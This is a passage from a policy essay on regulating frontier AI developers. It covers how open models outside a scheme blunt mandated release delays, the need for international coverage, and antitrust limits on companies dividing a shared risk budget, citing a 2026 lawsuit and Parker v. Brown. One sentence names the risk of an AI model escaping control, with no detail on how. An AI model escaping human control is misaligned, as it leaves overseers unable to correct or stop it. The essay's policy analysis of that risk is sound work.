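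These gaps limit what some precautions can achieve. Suppose a regulator makes the covered developers hold each new model back for six months. An open model three months behind would then reach the public before the closed ones, unless its developer makes progress by copying released models. The delay would still give the covered developers time to make their own models safer, but it would reduce misuse less than the regulator expected. The gap is more helpful for the risk that a model escapes control, since the most capable systems would mostly be inside the scheme.

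A government can require foreign companies to comply before they sell in its market. But it can't stop people elsewhere from running a downloaded model, and the resulting harm may cross its borders. Cotra concludes that safety standards will probably have to apply to the whole industry, including internationally. A scheme that divides the entire risk budget among developers almost requires such coverage to work.

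### Antitrust law and who sets the limit

Developers that agree on a limit without waiting for governments risk breaking antitrust law, because they are competitors. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing down AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

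Public statements in favour of a policy are weak evidence of an agreement by themselves. A private division of a risk budget would be much easier to challenge under antitrust law, because the companies would fix a total and assign each other shares. If a smaller share meant fewer or later models, the effect on customers would resemble that of a cartel's production quotas.

Under a limit set by law, each developer owes its duty to the government and doesn't need a promise from its rivals. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld a California program that restricted raisin sales because the state had imposed it, even though growers had helped set it up. A federal limit would rest on an act of Congress. Informal encouragement from officials would give companies much less protection from antitrust claims.

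The Nash rule suits this arrangement fairly well, since each developer decides alone how far to cut its risk. But with spillovers, a developer's requirement depends on what its rivals do. If companies exchanged safety plans directly, they might also reveal costs and release dates. The regulator could avoid this by collecting the plans itself and telling each developer only its own requirement.

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the United States to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to *DW11's Shortform* (2026). In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share testing methods, but probably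 not to let them divide a risk budget.

The companies would still have common interests if a regulator made the decision. They would compete over how the collective limit is divided, but a looser limit would save all of them capital, and US law generally protects competitors that lobby the government together.
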